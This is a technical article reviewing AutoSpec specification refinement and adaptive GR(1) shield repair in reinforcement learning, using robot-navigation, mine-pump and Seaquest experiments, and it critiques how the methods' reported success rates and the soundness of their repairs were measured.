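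A proof that no controller can guarantee a specification covers the worst case, and a policy could still satisfy the specification on almost every run. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) describes a mine pump that must stay off while methane is present. If the specification also requires that high water always eventually clears, no controller can guarantee both, because the methane might never go away. In the paper's simulator, however, methane has a 25% chance of clearing at each step, so it lasts another 20 steps only 0.3% of the time.

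If a requirement is impossible to satisfy, its owner can keep the formula and train the policy to violate it as little as possible, as Cai and colleagues do. Because the formula is unchanged, the policy still counts as failing the specification.

### AutoSpec: a more detailed specification

AutoSpec, the method used in the 100-room test, is for specifications that give too little guidance. It handles formulas in SpectRL, a language that combines reach-avoid tasks using "then" and "or". A program turns the formula into a graph in which the nodes are regions and each edge is a reach-avoid task with its own policy. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* introduced both this construction and DiRL. The program builds the graph from the formula alone, so the graph can contain an edge between two regions with no direct path between them.

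The user sets a threshold p, and the learning algorithm trains a policy for each edge. If an edge's policy succeeds with probability below p, AutoSpec records sample runs and tries four changes to the graph in a fixed order. It trains a policy for each candidate and keeps the first change that raises the edge's success probability above p. Every change has to be sound, meaning that every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. "Reach GOAL through the wide door" is a sound replacement for "reach GOAL", but "reach GOAL or the corridor" is not.

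On the edge from MID to GOAL, the four procedures work as follows:

1. **SeqRefine** narrows the regions. If part of GOAL lies in a blocked room, the program draws the smallest convex shape around the points in GOAL that sample runs reached and drops the rest. If runs fail near a narrow door, it draws a similar shape around the last few positions before each failure and forbids that area.
2. **AddRefine** adds a stop on the way. It takes the halfway point of each successful run, draws a shape around these points and requires the robot to pass through it. This splits one long task into two shorter ones.
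3. **PastRefine** divides MID with a straight line that separates the starting points of successful runs from those of failed ones, and keeps the successful side. If MID contains a dead end, which is part of the losing set, the robot must now enter MID somewhere else.
4. **OrRefine** looks for another region with an edge to GOAL, say SIDE, and adds a route from MID through SIDE.

Narrowing a region or adding a stop can only exclude runs, so the first three changes are sound. OrRefine adds a route, but a robot on that route must still travel from MID to GOAL and obey the original safety rule throughout, so it also satisfies the old formula.

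Each procedure had its own test in a nine-room environment, with DiRL as the learning algorithm and five random seeds.

| Change | Problem in the original specification | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target | Part of the goal region is blocked | 15 | 85 |
| SeqRefine, safe region | The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | 30 | 75 |
| AddRefine | The route is too long for one policy | 20 | 90 |
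| PastRefine | Some starting points can't reach the goal | 40 | 80 |

OrRefine made a task achievable even though its direct route had never succeeded. On the 100-room task, success rose from almost zero to about 60%. In randomly generated 100-room buildings, it rose from about 20% to 60% according to the main text, or to about 50% according to the appendix. AutoSpec couldn't help when used with LSTS, because it needs some successful runs to work from.

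None of these results reaches the 99% threshold used in all the experiments. Under the published algorithm, AutoSpec would have rejected the changes in the table, so the experiments must have used a looser rule. The paper explains only that such a high threshold makes improvements easier to see.

The before and after figures may also come from different tests. The nine-room simulator draws each starting point from the edge's source region and each goal position from its target region, so narrowing either region can make the test easier. Suppose the policy in the PastRefine test always failed from half of the starting points and succeeded from 80% of the others. Removing the first half would raise its success rate from 40% to 80%, even if the policy stayed the same. Within a longer task this change is legitimate, because the previous policy now has to bring the robot to the better side of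 the region, but the gain is real only if that policy can do so.

The overall rates are products of separately measured edge rates, not results from complete runs. A robot that has just entered MID is at its border, while an edge test can start anywhere inside it, so the true overall rate could be higher or lower.

### Which sub-policies AutoSpec reuses

The paper gives two accounts of what happens after the specification changes. In the printed algorithm, the learner trains a new set of policies for the entire graph, but the paragraph on the amount of computation describes new training only for the changed edges.

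The timings fit the second account. DiRL took about 240 seconds for eight edges, or 30 seconds per edge. AutoSpec trained four to seven additional edges, which should bring the total to 360 to 450 seconds. The measured average was 390. Retraining all eight edges would have brought the total to at least 480 or so, so the experiments seem to have kept the policies for unchanged edges. Neither account includes passing old weights to a changed edge, so its new policy presumably starts from scratch.

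Keeping a policy is safe only if its task hasn't changed. When PastRefine shrinks MID, the policy from START to MID has a smaller target, even though a different edge failed. If that policy reaches the remaining part of MID on only 60% of runs, the whole task can succeed on at most 60% of runs. An engineer should therefore retest the neighbouring policies after each change.

The extra 150 seconds of training also complicate the comparison with plain DiRL, which didn't receive them. DiRL's success rate had stopped improving at about 20%, so more time probably wouldn't have let it catch up, but a control with equal training time would have tested this.

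### GR(1) repair: when an assumption fails

Georgescu and colleagues address a different problem, in which the environment stops behaving as the designers assumed. Their agent uses a shield computed from a specification in GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas all have the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". The assumptions describe the environment, and the guarantees describe what the agent must do. Each side can contain starting conditions, rules for single steps, and goals that must come true again and again. Computing a controller takes polynomial time for GR(1) but double-exponential time for full LTL, so GR(1) makes it practical to compute a new shield while the agent is in use.

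The mine pump has two guarantees. When the water is high, the pump must run at the next step, and when methane is present, it must be off at the next step. The designers assume that two steps of pumping clear the high water and that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees contradict each other.

The repair uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit examples. It first weakens the assumptions until they allow the run that just happened, here by deleting the one about high water and methane. Weaker assumptions make the agent's task harder, because the guarantees must now hold in more situations. A second program checks whether any controller can still meet them. If none can, it returns a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program then weakens the guarantees until no counter-strategy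 remains. For the pump, the first guarantee becomes "when the water is high and there is no methane, the pump must run". Finally, the program computes a new shield.

The repaired specification is always achievable according to the model. The new assumptions allow everything the old ones allowed, and any run that met the old guarantees also meets the new ones. The agent can still comply from its current state, so it can continue without a restart.

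Choosing which guarantee to weaken requires a human judgement about which failure is worse, because logic alone doesn't determine the choice. Allowing the pump to run in methane would also remove the contradiction, but Georgescu and colleagues rule this out because it could cause an explosion. They describe the repair as autonomous, even though it depends on this judgement.

The DQN agents were trained in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, then tested in one where the two could. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

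| Controller | Reward in the test | Runs that met the repaired guarantees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0 |
| Agent with a fixed shield | −747 | 0 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100 |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100 |

Whenever no action met both guarantees, the fixed shield in the table let the agent's own choice through, and every test run then broke the methane rule at some point. The adaptive shield prevented this with only a small loss of reward. The fixed controller in the last row followed the same rules but handled pumping costs much worse, which shows the advantage of learning.

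The second test used a modified version of the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must never run out of oxygen and must keep rescuing divers at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, and a full tank holds 64 units of oxygen. The designers assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but during the test the rate permanently doubled when the tank fell to 48. A full tank then lasts 32 steps. Round trips to the two deepest levels take 34 and 46 steps, so the submarine can no longer make them safely. The repair deleted both rescue goals and kept the oxygen rule.

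The submarine never ran out of oxygen in test runs with the adaptive shield, but it ran out on every run with a fixed shield. This success rate measures only whether the submarine followed the oxygen rule, not whether it abandoned rescues. The average reward was 59, compared with 225 in training, and Georgescu and colleagues suggest the agent might need retraining to perform well again.

### Whether a changed requirement can hide a failure

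Changing a specification after a policy fails can make the failure look like success. The robot that reaches GOAL on 15% of runs would score 100% on "reach GOAL or stay in the building" without having improved.

AutoSpec's soundness condition prevents this kind of change. If a policy satisfies the new formula on 85% of runs, it also satisfies the old one on at least 85%. This holds only if the starting states stay the same. If PastRefine removed the difficult part of START itself, the success rate could rise just because the test no longer included those starts.

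The condition also covers only what is written in the formula. Soundness therefore can't guarantee that a refined specification stays true to the user's original intent, although Ambadkar (2026) claims in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that AutoSpec guarantees this. The owner of a delivery robot might write "reach GOAL" and expect the robot to use every shelf in GOAL. A refined formula that leaves out half of GOAL is still sound, but the robot may never learn to serve the shelves in that half. The excluded half may even be reachable, and have been left out only because early policies never went there. The refined formula is best treated as a training aid, so the final test should use the original formula and the original starting states.

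In GR(1) repair, by contrast, meeting the old guarantees implies meeting the new ones, but a policy can meet the new guarantees on every run without ever meeting the old ones. The repair therefore needs its own justification, and the two experiments differ in this respect.

The repair to the mine pump's specification is easy to defend. When high water and methane do not occur together, the new guarantees require exactly what the old ones did. When they do, the old specification requires nothing, because its assumption has failed, while the new one still requires the pump to stay off. The new specification as a whole is therefore stricter than the old one and would pass AutoSpec's soundness test.

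The Seaquest repair would not pass. Without the two rescue goals, the specification no longer requires deep rescues, even in games where oxygen runs down at the normal rate and the submarine could make them. This doesn't matter in the game where the rate has already doubled, but it does if the owner keeps the repaired specification for later games. A narrower repair could require deep rescues until the faster rate begins. This appears achievable, because a submarine that turned back at that moment would be no deeper than 64 and would need 32 of its remaining 48 units of oxygen to surface. Georgescu and colleagues did not test this version.

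Before accepting a weaker guarantee, an owner should see the evidence that the old one is impossible to meet and decide whether losing it is tolerable. The weaker guarantee should apply only where the old one can't be met. The evaluation should also report how often the agent satisfies each guarantee, especially when the impossibility proof covers only the worst case.
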